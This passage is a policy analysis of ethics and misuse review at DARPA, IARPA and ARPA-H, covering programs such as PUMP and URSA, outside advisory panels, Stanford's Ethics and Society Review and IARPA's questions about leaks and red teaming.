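The concern is also hard to find in the program's technical requirements. DARPA set targets for the electrodes' current, conductivity, wear and strain, for the prototype's efficiency, thrust and water flow, and for the accuracy of the computer model. None concerned the field outside the pump or its effect on sea life. DARPA's list of the technical information required in proposals did not cover these effects either. The manager may have arranged for someone else to study them, and a call for proposals would not need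 to mention that. Even so, a company could have met every target with a pump that harmed fish. A limit on the field's strength at a fixed distance from the hull, for example, would have given the designers a reason to contain the field.

Susan Swithenbank, the manager who launched PUMP, then left the program. Her successor, Christine Sanders, described its progress to Magnetics Magazine for *Seeking the Ultimate in Marine Stealth*, which covered the electrodes and upcoming tests at Navy sites but not the environment. The call for proposals assumed that the program would start in February 2024 and run for 42 months, into the middle of 2027. DARPA's *Principles of Undersea Magnetohydrodynamic Pumps* already lists it as complete, without giving a reason or any findings about sea life. On the public evidence, PUMP belongs under "concerns only recorded". It had a plan for research, but any results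 are not public.

### One scholar and fifty programs

DARPA starts an average of 50 programs a year, or about one a week, according to its *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024). If PUMP's planned length is typical, around 175 programs would be running at any time. The visiting scholar also had to design the process, train outside advisers and do research. The advert for the 2025 post mentions "ELSI Advisors" and an "ELSI Facilitator" as colleagues, but not how many there were or how much of their time DARPA paid for.

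The National Research Council's estimate of less than one full-time employee was for a quick screening, not a long conversation about every program. If each assessment took two days of preparation, discussion and writing, one person could complete fifty in 100 working days. Spending one day a year on each of 175 running programs would bring the total to 275 days, which is more than one person's working year. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that a very small staff could question new programs and would struggle to follow them afterward.

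Expertise is probably a bigger constraint than time. Nobody knows enough about submarine drives, gene editing and computer chips to ask good questions about all three. Crootof acknowledged this and recruited outside specialists, although she sometimes had to hold the conversation without one. She compared the questioning to the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which every safeguard has holes but several layers catch more than one does, so she wanted managers, their assistants and the performers to ask questions too.

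Her greatest worry was that people would come to treat the assessment as a worksheet. She told Frazier and colleagues that the process would have failed if people had one conversation and considered the matter closed. She preferred to have these conversations "early and often" because results raise new questions. For example, a device may work in a form that nobody expected, which removes some of the original concerns and creates others.

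This is good advice, but it depends on a culture that is hard to maintain with DARPA's staff turnover. Crootof thought the turnover would bring fresh ideas to the visiting scholar's post. A required form is a poor substitute for thought, but it at least remains when its author leaves. The safest arrangement would probably include both a required form and someone with time to discuss it.

Frazier raised the opposite worry, that ethical advice during research comes too early to affect how soldiers eventually use a technology. Crootof answered that early choices can be easy to make and have large effects later. For instance, if a program makes a low price one of its measures of success, researchers will look for a different design from the start, and many more people may be able to afford the result. Another DARPA program, Intrinsic Cognitive Security, is looking for ways to protect augmented-reality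 headsets from attackers, who might make soldiers sick or corrupt the data soldiers see. The program began before manufacturers had settled on a standard design. Makers of internet-connected household devices, by contrast, mostly left security until later, and insecure products spread widely.

A program is easiest to change early, when people know least about which changes it needs. Crootof observed that the developers of the internet's first protocols might have foreseen email in 1969, but hardly social media or telemedicine. Early review is therefore most useful for problems already visible in the plan, such as a strong magnetic field in the sea. Someone has to keep looking for other problems as the program proceeds, and the public descriptions of DARPA's process are least specific about this continuing review.

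### Forecasting misuse

In reply to DARPA's 2023 request, the think tank Institute for Progress proposed putting numbers on the risks (*How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk*, 2023). DARPA would first consult a wide range of people to list what could go wrong. Forecasters would then estimate the probability that an adversary would misuse, steal or copy the technology within a given period, and how much damage would follow. A 2% chance of a catastrophe may deserve more attention than a 50% chance of a nuisance, but the two can easily look alike in a list of concerns without numbers.

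DARPA could use the estimates to decide whether to start a program and in what order to develop related technologies. If a new kind of attack and the defense against it are both feasible, the agency might fund the defense first. The Institute for Progress also suggested that DARPA help design prizes and advance purchase commitments for technologies that benefit everyone but that companies have little reason to fund.

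The institute considered a dedicated team, the Tech Council and the program managers as possible forecasters. The program managers know the technology best but may play down its risks. The institute also wanted red teams and security experts to check the forecasts. It cited the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study in which an hour of training improved people's accuracy by about 14% over a year.

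Because some forecasts take decades to check, the institute recommended concentrating on smaller questions that would be settled while the forecasters were still at DARPA. Their record on these would show how far to trust them on larger ones. This is the proposal's most useful feature, because it would give an agency with little institutional memory an ongoing record of its forecasters' accuracy. It is also the proposal's weakest point, because someone who is good at predicting next year's technical results may be no better than others at predicting a rare disaster in 2045. Forecasts of theft are especially hard to score, since a successful theft may never be discovered, and the forecasters would then wrongly get credit for a low estimate.

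A numerical estimate would still be harder to dismiss than a vague concern. A manager who went ahead despite an estimated 10% chance of serious misuse would have to dispute the estimate or argue that the benefits justified the risk. Crootof's published questions cover foreseeable misuse but not its probability, and there is no public evidence that DARPA adopted the institute's method.

The institute also wanted program managers to answer these questions before approval: how quickly and accurately an adversary could develop the technology, how likely it was to spread and with what consequences, and which types of risk were acceptable. It recommended asking these questions again when DARPA hands a technology over. As an example of earlier foresight, it cited the speed and altitude limits on commercial GPS equipment, a safeguard introduced when the technology reached the market.

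One of its models was the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a medical research agency built on DARPA's pattern, which expanded the Heilmeier questions to include how people might misuse a program and how to prevent it. This small formal difference from DARPA could be important in practice, because ARPA-H managers must address misuse in the standard case for a program, while DARPA managers discuss it in a separate conversation and may be able to leave it out of their presentation to the director.

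### What happened after 2024

DARPA intended the post to continue. Applications for the 2025 scholar closed in June 2024, and Crootof said in July that interviews were under way and that she hoped for successors in 2026 and 2027. There is no public record of a successor and no public confirmation that DARPA abolished the post.

Two undated job adverts on ClearanceJobs give some evidence of the wider effort. *Program Analyst/ELSI SETA* sought an analyst to support DARPA's "ELSI Team" at the agency's headquarters in Arlington, Virginia. The team worked across all the technical offices, and the analyst would help existing programs set up their own ethics activities. The other advert, for a policy adviser with similar duties, has the reference number 25-077, which may indicate 2025. If so, the team outlasted Crootof's term, and some of its staff were working on the monitoring that her assessment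 could not provide.

Stephen Winchell became director in May 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Stephen Winchell*, after running the AI and autonomy portfolio at another Pentagon office. Tompkins had publicly backed the effort, but there is no public statement from Winchell that continues or withdraws that support. There is also no public record of whether new programs still go through an ELSI assessment before the director approves them.

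## Outside advisers attached to a program

DARPA's agency-wide ELSI assessment takes place before any company or university has explained how it would do the work. An ELSI panel, a group of outside experts who advise a single program, can start just as early and stay for the life of the program. Its members can read proposals, question the engineers and react to results. DARPA has used such advisers in synthetic biology, gene editing, brain implants and military autonomy. Like a visiting scholar who sees each program once, they can only advise, but they have much better access.

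### The Living Foundries committee

Living Foundries was a DARPA program in synthetic biology, which redesigns living cells to do useful jobs such as making chemicals. According to the National Academies, its advisory committee had five tasks:

1. help write the calls for proposals
2. read every incoming proposal and flag possible problems in advance
3. follow the research and flag new problems as they arose
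4. advise on how to release and publicize results
5. consider how people might apply the results

The second task makes up for the early timing of the agency-wide assessment, because the danger in biology often lies in the method a laboratory proposes. The fourth task matters for a similar reason, since a published method for altering a microbe can itself be hazardous, and nobody can take it back.

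The committee began in 2012 with a day-long meeting to introduce DARPA's program officials to the ethical issues in synthetic biology. Its members were also to meet program managers individually and join the researchers at retreats. The National Academies' account was written early in the committee's work and describes plans as much as practice. It gives no example of the committee flagging a proposal or delaying a publication.

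The committee could speak directly to the researchers, but its feedback reached DARPA's director through the program manager. If a member told the manager that a project was too dangerous to fund, the manager could fix the problem, disagree, or pass on a milder version of the objection, and the director might never learn what the member had said. The researchers had little reason to take the matter higher, since the manager controlled their funding.

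There was also no set procedure for handling a serious objection, because DARPA expected cases to vary too much for one process to suit them all. A leaking laboratory and a sensitive publication do need different remedies, but that is a poor reason not to settle who must be told. For instance, DARPA could have required any written objection from two members to reach the director within a week, without specifying the response.

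DARPA encouraged the members to discuss their work with anyone they chose, inside or outside the agency, so a member whom the manager ignored could go to the director, Congress or a newspaper. Many government advisers have less freedom to speak. But DARPA's rules protect the contents of proposals, so a member probably could not have described the project that caused the worry. Going public would also damage the trust that an adviser's access depends on, so members would probably do so only in an extreme case.

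### The URSA drone program

Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) was a DARPA program to help soldiers in a city distinguish hostile people from everyone else. In *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (Williams, 2019), its manager, Army Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, illustrated the problem with a van speeding toward a checkpoint at 55 miles an hour. Soldiers have about 15 seconds to decide whether it is carrying explosives or children. They cannot see inside, so they use signals such as a stop sign, a flare or, if the rules allow, warning shots, and watch how the driver responds. A driver who misses one signal may be distracted, while one who ignores several is more worrying but still not necessarily an enemy.

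URSA was meant to do the same thing ahead of a moving patrol. Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* described a version in which a drone would approach an unknown person, give a warning or an instruction such as "turn north", and observe the reaction. It might repeat this several times before sending the person's responses, with video and location data, to a human who would help decide what to do.

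DARPA hired four companies for the first phase: Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems, SRI International and Soar Technology. Their contracts totaled $22.6 million. The phase was to last 18 months and end with a demonstration by each company, after which DARPA expected to keep about two of them.

Root brought in the advisers before he signed those contracts. He told FCW (2019), a magazine on government technology, that a panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and other academics met every quarter and gave written technical guidance. He wanted the panel partly because harm comes in degrees. A spoken message can frighten someone, a drone in the face can enrage them, and a warning shot can kill. The companies, Root said, "just want a number", so somebody had to turn a vague instruction to avoid harm into something an engineer could use.

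Root said that "we" had not tried early ethics advice before. But seven years earlier, the Living Foundries committee had been set up in another part of DARPA to help write calls for proposals. Root may have been speaking only for his own office. If he meant the whole agency, his remark is a small example of how quickly DARPA staff lose track of the agency's earlier work.

One of the advisers was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank. He told Defense One he was surprised that DARPA had chosen URSA for this experiment, because a system under human supervision did not seem to raise many hard ethical questions. He thought the difficulty was in what the system told its operator. He was comfortable with automation that presents facts and less so with automation that makes judgments. For example, the system could report the fact that a man has ignored two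 instructions. If it instead drew a red box around him labeled "hostile," it would be making a judgment that a tired soldier might not notice.

### From legal rules to design changes

The fullest explanation of how the advisers worked comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit organization that does research for the Pentagon. It had a team on URSA's legal and ethical analysis, which DARPA paid for. Two of its members, Daniels and Williams (2020), in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, show how a rule of war can become a technical requirement:

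1. The law of war requires soldiers to treat a person of unknown status as a civilian.
2. A system that is unsure about someone must therefore check with its operator before it acts in a way that might do that person disproportionate harm.
3. The operator needs time to look at the evidence and disagree.
4. The designers must therefore count the seconds that the machine takes to reach its conclusion and leave enough of them for the human.

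With Root's van, the machine and the operator would have to share 15 seconds. If a program's staff discovered this after building the software, they might have to start again, or might let the machine decide without saying so.

Daniels and Williams also recommend walking through an imagined mission step by step to find each point where control passes between machine and person. They want developers to keep a separate written record of legal and ethical concerns, in plain language, much as they already do for technical risks. Subcontractors may use different names for the same component, which makes it hard for an outside reviewer to work out what the whole system does.

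Daniels and Williams's most awkward observation is that little was known about how reliably software recognizes certain kinds of human behavior in images, even though URSA had to interpret human behavior. They concluded that early review shows funders which studies to pay for. A stricter reviewer might have said the program should wait for those studies.

According to Crootof, URSA's advisers asked for a system that was easier to understand, with a more intuitive interface that was less likely to bias its user. The companies changed their designs, giving operators more information and more options. This lowered the risk of some accidents and helped the system follow the operator's intentions. On the scale of four outcomes, this is "work redesigned", and it is better supported than anything in the public record of the privacy panel or the Living Foundries committee.

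### The comparison that DARPA abandoned

In a 2024 interview with Frazier and colleagues, Crootof said she had served on the working group of a DARPA program that had planned an experiment without telling the group. One track of the program would use the group's advice and another would not, so that DARPA could see how valuable the advice was. She did not name the program, but she very probably meant URSA, because she tells the same story about URSA in her essay, including the companies' remark that the ethical advice was simply good engineering.

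DARPA gave up the experiment because the companies did not want to build a version without the advice for comparison. The program stayed on schedule. Crootof said the company that had adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet all the technical targets and go on to the next phase.

This is the best evidence that any DARPA panel has improved a program, but it is weak. If four companies competed and exactly one was going to succeed, there was a one in four chance that it would be the most receptive one even if the advice made no difference. Being on track to succeed could also have made the company more receptive, since a well-organized team that is ahead of schedule has time to take suggestions and would probably have met its targets without them.

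Crootof is also the only public source for the result. She had been one of the advisers, she learned of the experiment afterward, and by the time of the interview her job was to promote this kind of advice at DARPA. There is no public record of the recommendations, which company adopted which, or the companies' scores. She said the companies welcomed every recommendation, but if one of them adopted the most, the others must have left some out, which her account doesn't explain. It would be most useful to know what they left out, because that would show what engineers do with advice that is expensive or inconvenient.

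Companies that could have ignored the advice took it, which is more convincing than a favorable survey response. But they were under some pressure to do so, because they were competing for a place in the next phase of Root's program and knew, or could easily have guessed, that he valued the panel.

The targets were also technical, so a system could meet them and still be bad for the civilians it approaches. DARPA could have tested the effect on civilians without making anyone build an inferior drone. Soldiers could have watched the same recorded encounters on the old and new interfaces while testers counted how often they mistook a civilian for a threat. Or DARPA could have given two companies the advice immediately and the other two six months later, and run the same tests on all four in between.

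The second phase was to involve much more field testing, from 2020 to the spring of 2022. Kitware, a software company working on the program, wrote that it would also help analyze the legal, moral and ethical questions. People building the system would then do some of the ethical analysis. They would understand the system better than any outsider, but they would also be judging their own work.

### Gene drives, brain implants and machine ethics

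Experts in medicine, science, law and ethics advised the manager and researchers of DARPA's Safe Genes program, according to the agency's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024). The program developed ways to control, counter and reverse the effects of gene editing. Its subjects included gene drives, genetic changes designed to pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring so that they spread through a wild population.

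Safe Genes also tried to influence people it did not fund. Crootof reports that the program brought together interested groups to draft a code of ethics for gene drive research. DARPA lists codes among the program's publications. It also lists a standard introduction to gene drives for the general public and a study of how projects to control disease-carrying insects had dealt with local communities.

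A code for the whole field makes sense for gene drives because mosquitoes carrying one could cross a border, and care taken in DARPA's own laboratories would not protect anyone from a careless release elsewhere. But a code can be enforced only if funders, journals or regulators make it a condition of something researchers want. DARPA could require its own researchers to follow one, but other researchers would have to be persuaded. It is also very hard to measure whether a code has made a laboratory more careful.

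DARPA's research on brain implants in the 2010s had an advisory panel of academics, medical ethicists and scientists. The panel supplemented the human-subjects boards and could look beyond the volunteers to consider how an implant that alters mood or memory might affect soldiers who receive it later.

Two more recent programs study ethics directly. One of them, In the Moment, studies what makes people trust a human decision-maker in a fast-moving situation, and whether they would trust an algorithm with similar values as much. Its test case is battlefield triage, where medics decide whom to treat first and experts often disagree. Because there is no agreed right answer, the researchers have to choose whose judgment the algorithm should resemble, and outside advisers have an obvious role in that choice.

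In a podcast about In the Moment, DARPA (2024) thanked performers and advisers including people from Soar Technology, Kitware and the Institute for Defense Analyses, all of which had worked on URSA. The overlap may help the agency, because the organizations that do the work may retain lessons about explaining a machine's reasoning better than its short-term managers do. It also means some of the people who assess the ethics of DARPA's programs depend on DARPA for repeat business.

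The other program is Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). It is developing benchmarks, tested in simulation, to measure how well autonomous weapons and vehicles could behave ethically in different military situations, but it does not build these systems. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Launches Ethics Program for Autonomous Systems* lists Kitware, Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales in Australia among the contractors. DARPA promised in its call for proposals that an ELSI group would advise them throughout.

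Advice matters more here than in most programs because other people may rely on the benchmark for years, and a flaw in it could let many bad systems pass. Crootof hopes for a shared scale, so that engineers, officials and critics of autonomous weapons mean the same thing when they call a system ready. DARPA defines "military operational values" as the principles that guide military personnel in their operations, and treats adherence to the commander's intent as central. But a machine could follow a commander's intent perfectly when the intent was wrong, so the main question for the advisers to press is whether the benchmark can distinguish obedience from ethical conduct.

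The latest news of ASIMOV's work covers its start. In January 2025, ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* reported that a team from Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales would try to measure how ethically difficult a task is separately from how well a system performs it. The separation is useful because a delivery robot with a perfect record may never have faced a hard choice.

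### Measured studies of review outside defense

Civilian researchers have published much better data on this kind of review. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review began in 2020, in partnership with a university institute that funds AI research. Researchers who win a grant do not get the money until they have completed the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

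1. Applicants write a statement, often about a page long, on the risks that their project poses to society and what they will do about them.
2. The institute chooses the proposals it would like to fund on their merits.
3. At least two professors from different fields read each of these and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The applicants see the comments but not the rating.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects. It clears some proposals and asks the other applicants to respond.
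5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute releases the money.

The usual human-subjects boards could not do this job because, under federal rules, they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. The whole exchange takes one or two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. It asked for a response on all six large ones and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. The panel could delay funding and recommend against a grant, but the institute made the final decision. It is not yet known what would happen if the two disagreed.

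Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced the design of their research. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, although more than a third of those whose proposals had passed without further questions would do so only if they had to.

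Interviews suggested a more modest effect. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change to their project, and two of those described a significant one. One engineer's team, studying how buildings affect well-being, was considering making privacy its main research question. Six more researchers expected a change but were at too early a stage to name one. Five saw no effect. The last said the panel's points might have mattered, but they concerned data the team had already collected.

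Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what researchers thought or did before the review, that they had no comparison group, and that a few people had applied for the grant because they liked the idea of the review. Still, the panel raised issues that applicants had missed on 26 of the 35 small projects, and dual use was among the most common.

The panel's handling of dual use was less reassuring. One team wanted to build AI models that analyze satellite images for environmental purposes, and acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use them for surveillance. The team argued that such governments already had better data, and promised to concentrate on sustainability. The panel pointed out that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, then cleared the project without asking for a reply. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work,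 which an oppressive employer might want to use. After some discussion, the team promised to explain its privacy protections in all its papers, and the panel accepted that.

Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that funds the grants, described a later project to build a tool that predicts how toxic new chemicals would be, which could also help someone design a poison. The researchers proposed guidance for users and some monitoring, but the panel wanted more. The researchers then consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel, which began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. By then the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, and misuse had come up in 61% of the institute's projects.

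The Stanford survey relies on researchers' self-reports. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) instead examines their behavior. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, can flag a paper for ethical problems. Nishi and colleagues found 1,857 flagged papers that were then rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to a later public version and compared the two versions of each by hand.

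| Change after the ethics flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly a change of wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| A change to methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the paper had been rejected. The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and some changes made after a flag may have had other causes. Only three of the 25 authors the team invited agreed to an interview. Still, 446 pairs of documents are stronger evidence than a few dozen recollections.

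The two reviews differ mainly in timing. Stanford's panel comments before the work starts, while a conference reviewer comments after the experiments are done. A DARPA panel like URSA's is early enough to affect the work. But the conference study suggests that researchers' concessions tend to last only as long as the reviewer has something they want. DARPA's panels have nothing to withhold, so they depend on a program manager who does.

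Another approach is to place advisers in the laboratory. Socio-Technical Integration Research, a project led by Erik Fisher at Arizona State University, placed social scientists and humanities scholars among working scientists, typically for about 12 weeks. The visitors regularly asked the scientists what decision they were facing, what they were considering, what else they could do and what might follow. Someone who is there every week can discuss a decision before it is made, while a quarterly panel will often miss that chance. Published accounts describe changes in laboratory practice as well as in conversation, but the visiting scholars largely wrote them, so they have the same weakness as Crootof's account of URSA.

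### The charge of co-optation

Critics of ethics panels suspect that the panels make a program look respectable without changing anything important. The National Academies warned about a mild form of this, in which a panel is gradually co-opted. A harsher criticism is that an agency may want the panel mainly to help its own reputation.

URSA's publicity gives the critics some support. Defense One called ethics the program's key innovation in a headline while the companies were still in their first phase. Root told the magazine he did not know whether the technology would work, "but we know it will be far more ethical". The only basis for this at that point was the existence of the panel. DARPA's official biography of Root describes URSA's legal and ethical analysis as an exemplar. The program got the credit before there were any results, and would presumably have kept it even if the companies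 had ignored every recommendation.

Researchers also notice this benefit. In the Stanford survey, 73% agreed that the review made public criticism of their project less likely, including everyone the panel had asked for a response. The review may reduce criticism by improving projects, but a panel's approval could also protect a project that had not improved.

Defenders of outside advisers answer that engineers like and use the advice, which makes it more valuable than a veto nobody dares to use. This argument has some merit. An operator who sees more and has more options is less likely to harm a civilian, whatever DARPA's motives were. People are also more candid with an adviser than with a judge. When funding was at stake in Stanford's review, some of the first applicants listed their projects' risks and then argued that those risks were unlikely. Stanford had to rewrite its form to ask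 what applicants would do about the risks.

But engineers' enthusiasm shows only that a panel can give advice they want. A clearer interface helps the soldier, the civilian and the company that hopes to sell the system. The harder question about URSA was whether anyone should build a machine that provokes strangers to judge their reactions. Root acknowledged that people could see URSA as a way to find targets, but said he preferred to think of it as a way to get civilians out of danger. Daniels and Williams stressed that it was not a weapons system. The drone itself was not a weapon, but its reports on who seemed hostile could easily have informed a decision to shoot. None of the public accounts describes the panel objecting to the program's purpose, or the companies following a recommendation even though it significantly reduced performance.

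The record therefore supports only the claim that these panels can improve a system DARPA has already decided to build. It is unfair to call a panel co-opted when the agency presents it as a source of technical advice, but much fairer when the agency cites it as proof that a program is ethical. URSA's advisers put their guidance in writing every quarter, so DARPA could easily settle some of this argument by publishing the unclassified parts, along with what each company did in response.

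## IARPA's questions about leaks, and the use of red teams

URSA's advisers considered how a drone should behave in the hands of American soldiers. Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, also wanted program managers to consider what an enemy would do with their inventions. About ten years after IARPA's founding, he told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that the agency now asked them four things because classified information leaked so often:

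- If the technology might not stay secret forever, would you regret having invented it?
- Does it have built-in safeguards, so that nobody could use it against the United States after a leak?
- Does it help the United States more than it would help others?
- Could someone misuse it with catastrophic results?

The longer list of questions he later gave Statecraft required managers to estimate how long a major rival would need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it, and how long a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources in the 2000s would need. Managers also had to say how much of the American lead would survive once a competitor followed, how foreign intelligence services might misread the program, whether defenses could be developed before or alongside offensive uses, and what design features would make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce. They had to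 suggest red team exercises that could help answer these questions. They also had to name people whose criticism they would respect, which would make those critics harder to dismiss later.

### Why plan for theft

Matheny thought people who work with secrets overestimate how safe those secrets are. They pass guards and gates every day and leave their phones outside special rooms, and the inconvenience persuades them that the protection works. History suggests otherwise, and he thought it prudent to assume at least a 10% chance that a given classified technology would be stolen.

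Even a 10% chance of theft matters a good deal. Suppose a program benefits the United States if it stays secret but harms the country more if a rival steals it. At a 10% chance of theft, the program breaks even when the harm is nine times the benefit. At 30%, it breaks even when the harm is only 2.3 times the benefit. An agency with ten such programs, each with an independent 10% risk, has a 65% chance of losing at least one to theft.

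The loss can easily exceed the gain when a technology suits a closed society better than an open one. Matheny's examples were cyberweapons and biological weapons. The United States has more computer systems to attack than its rivals do, and after a biological attack it might struggle to persuade people to take a vaccine. He thought encryption had the opposite effect, because democracies can tolerate private communication more easily than autocracies can.

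But if a rival would have invented the technology anyway, the United States loses only its lead time when the technology is stolen, and declining to do the research might leave it without a defense. Answering the question about regret honestly therefore requires an estimate of what rivals are already doing. That estimate is easy to distort, since a manager who wants the program approved can always say that China is close behind.

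Technology can also spread without theft, through sales. Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* reports that Matheny told a breakfast audience in 2017 that Google had bought a face recognition tool developed with IARPA's money. He counted such sales as good news, but a company may sell a product to customers IARPA never considered.

### One program, question by question

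Consider a hypothetical program to build a cheap device that recovers a conversation from the vibrations of a windowpane a kilometer away. Its manager might answer the questions as follows.

A major rival could copy the device in perhaps two years, or in months with the stolen software. A terrorist group could buy the parts but would struggle to write the software, so the software most needs protection.

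American officials, executives and lawyers work in glass offices beside public streets, while the most interesting foreign targets may already meet in rooms without windows. Any American advantage would also be brief, because targets would install thicker glass once they learned of the device. On these assumptions, the United States could lose more from a leak than it gained from the invention, and so might regret developing it.

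A foreign intelligence service that heard of the program might assume the device was already in use and start its own program. IARPA could reduce that risk by openly presenting the work as research on protecting buildings, provided this was true. The program could begin with a damping film for windows, which the government could install in embassies before anyone built a long-range version of the device.

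Safeguards are harder. The designers could keep the software on a government server so that a lost device would be useless, but field officers would then need a connection, which might expose them. As a red team exercise, IARPA could give a few engineers the program's published papers and a small budget and see how far they got in six months.

These answers would put the film first and add a requirement to the design, but they would not necessarily end the program. They would also miss an important danger, because almost every question concerns foreigners and thieves. An American police force that bought the device lawfully and used it without a warrant would not have leaked, stolen or copied anything. Matheny's question about catastrophic misuse might cover the police, but a manager could truthfully answer that eavesdropping is not a catastrophe.

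### Deciding what to keep secret

IARPA calls its security review of new programs research technology protection. Under Matheny, the review included a cost-benefit analysis that IARPA used to decide whether a program would be secret. Besides considering who had clearances, the staff asked whether the work needed a large crowd of volunteers and whether a public prize might solve the problem faster. Matheny sometimes expected the analysis to favor secrecy, then found that the benefits of secrecy were small and that IARPA could not have solved the problem in secret.

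The process is broader today. IARPA's *Research and Technology Protection* lists reviews before publication, advice on export controls and intellectual property, and checks on the risks that a program's goals, methods and researchers might create. IARPA also requires key researchers to disclose their career histories and other funding before it considers them for an award. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, praised the process in 2014 and recommended it to other agencies, so it began before Matheny became director.

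IARPA describes the need for classification as "rare" and says it does unrestricted research as far as possible. If a program publishes its methods, foreign governments will certainly read them, so the 10% estimate applies only to what the agency holds back. For most of IARPA's work, then, a manager answering the question about leaks should consider whether the agency would regret publishing.

The process, as officially described, is also narrower than an ethics review. The staff look for dangers to the intelligence agencies and the US government, and the description does not mention the people a new surveillance tool might be used to watch. Someone could therefore follow the process perfectly and still protect a harmful technology.

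### Testing every six months

In 2017, according to Government Executive, IARPA spent a quarter of its budget on independent testing and evaluation, and reviewed its contracts every six months to decide whether to continue funding them. Around 70% of its projects ended with an intelligence agency taking the result. Matheny wanted about 50%, because he thought a higher rate meant that the problems were too easy.

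The testers usually come from federally funded research centers, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, or from similar university centers. Matheny argued that their steady funding lets them report bad news without worrying about irritating the government. He was running RAND when he told Statecraft this, and he named RAND as one of these honest institutions, so he had some interest in praising them. But IARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, archived in December 2020, also supports his claim. It barred employees of these centers from bidding for a program's research money or joining a bidder's team, so the testers do not compete with the people they test.

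This arrangement could easily include a review of misuse. The testers have access, technical skill and a regular date on which funding can end. If IARPA gave 5% of its testing budget to teams acting as a thief or a hostile government, it would spend a little over 1% of its total budget on them. Matheny said agencies seldom do this because people are reluctant to break something they have spent years building, and because an agency can always say the job belongs to someone else.

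### What the questions changed

Matheny did not name a program that IARPA refused or redesigned because of a manager's answers. He told The Cipher Brief that he was proud of how conscientiously the managers thought about risk, but he was judging his own staff. He also doubted that anyone who foresaw disinformation would have declined to fund the internet, though they might have built in some defenses. This suggests that he expected the questions to lead to redesign more often than refusal. IARPA's deliberations are closed, so the questions may have had effects that outsiders cannot see, but the public evidence does not support even "concerns only recorded" for a particular program.

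Civil liberties officers consider some issues that the leak questions don't cover. Congress created the post of Civil Liberties Protection Officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), IARPA's parent, in 2004. The officer reports directly to the director of national intelligence, according to ODNI's *Civil Liberties, Privacy, and Transparency*, and can therefore take a concern past IARPA's management. ODNI's *Office of Civil Liberties, Privacy, and Transparency Annual Report* (2025) says that the officer's staff review individual projects and new technologies and advise on safeguards.

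In 2024 the staff completed 40 reviews, assessments and pieces of advice. Colleagues embedded in three ODNI centers, including the counterterrorism center, were available for informal consultation every day. IARPA had only an assigned point of contact. That is better than what Total Information Awareness had in 2002, when nobody required DARPA to consult the Pentagon's privacy experts, but a contact in another office probably hears less than an embedded colleague. The officer takes part in a binding process for foreigners' complaints about American signals intelligence, but that process gives the officer no veto over research.

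It is doubtful that Matheny's questions outlived his tenure. The list of Heilmeier questions that IARPA displayed two years after he left did not mention leaks or misuse, and even omitted the standard question about risks. This is weak evidence, because a public page for applicants may be shorter than the list managers use internally. More recent statements are about speed. IARPA's *Leadership* describes Russell Miller, the director since December 2025, as removing barriers to rapid delivery, and in April 2026 IARPA (2026) released five AI-focused research efforts under a framework called the Emerging Technology Accelerator. Neither source says whether managers still have to consider a leak.

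One of Matheny's ideas spread to another agency for a while. The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?* credits him with the question about misuse that ARPA-H, the health research agency, added to its list. It was the tenth and last question in ARPA-H's *The hidden questions behind the Heilmeier Questions* (2023). Candidates had to consider whether "bad actors" could exploit the results and whether the solution included safety mechanisms. The guide also listed dual use among the risks.

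Both were gone by August 2026. ARPA-H's *The Hidden Questions Behind The Heilmeier Questions* (2026) lists eight questions, and its section on risk covers technical failure, management and adoption. It tells candidates to devote 99% of their first one-page document to the first four questions and to answer the one on risk very briefly. When the Institute for Progress held up ARPA-H as a model, the written case had to address misuse. It no longer does, though reviewers may still raise the subject in conversation. Because such a list can be changed without legislation, a new director can quietly delete a question that a predecessor added.

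### Three activities called red teaming

The red team exercises that Matheny wanted differ from most of what the Pentagon calls red teaming. The term covers at least three activities, which need different people and happen at different times:

| Activity | What the team examines | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a finished system | A working network, weapon or AI model | Ways to break, deceive or enter it |
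| Arguing against a program plan | A proposal and its assumptions | Errors, neglected costs and better alternatives |
| Imagining an adversary's use of the result | A description of the technology as if it had succeeded | What a thief, rival or criminal would do with it |

A system can pass the first test and fail the third badly. A surveillance drone that nobody can jam or deceive is more useful to its owner, but also to a dictator who buys one. Passing the first test can therefore make the third more urgent.

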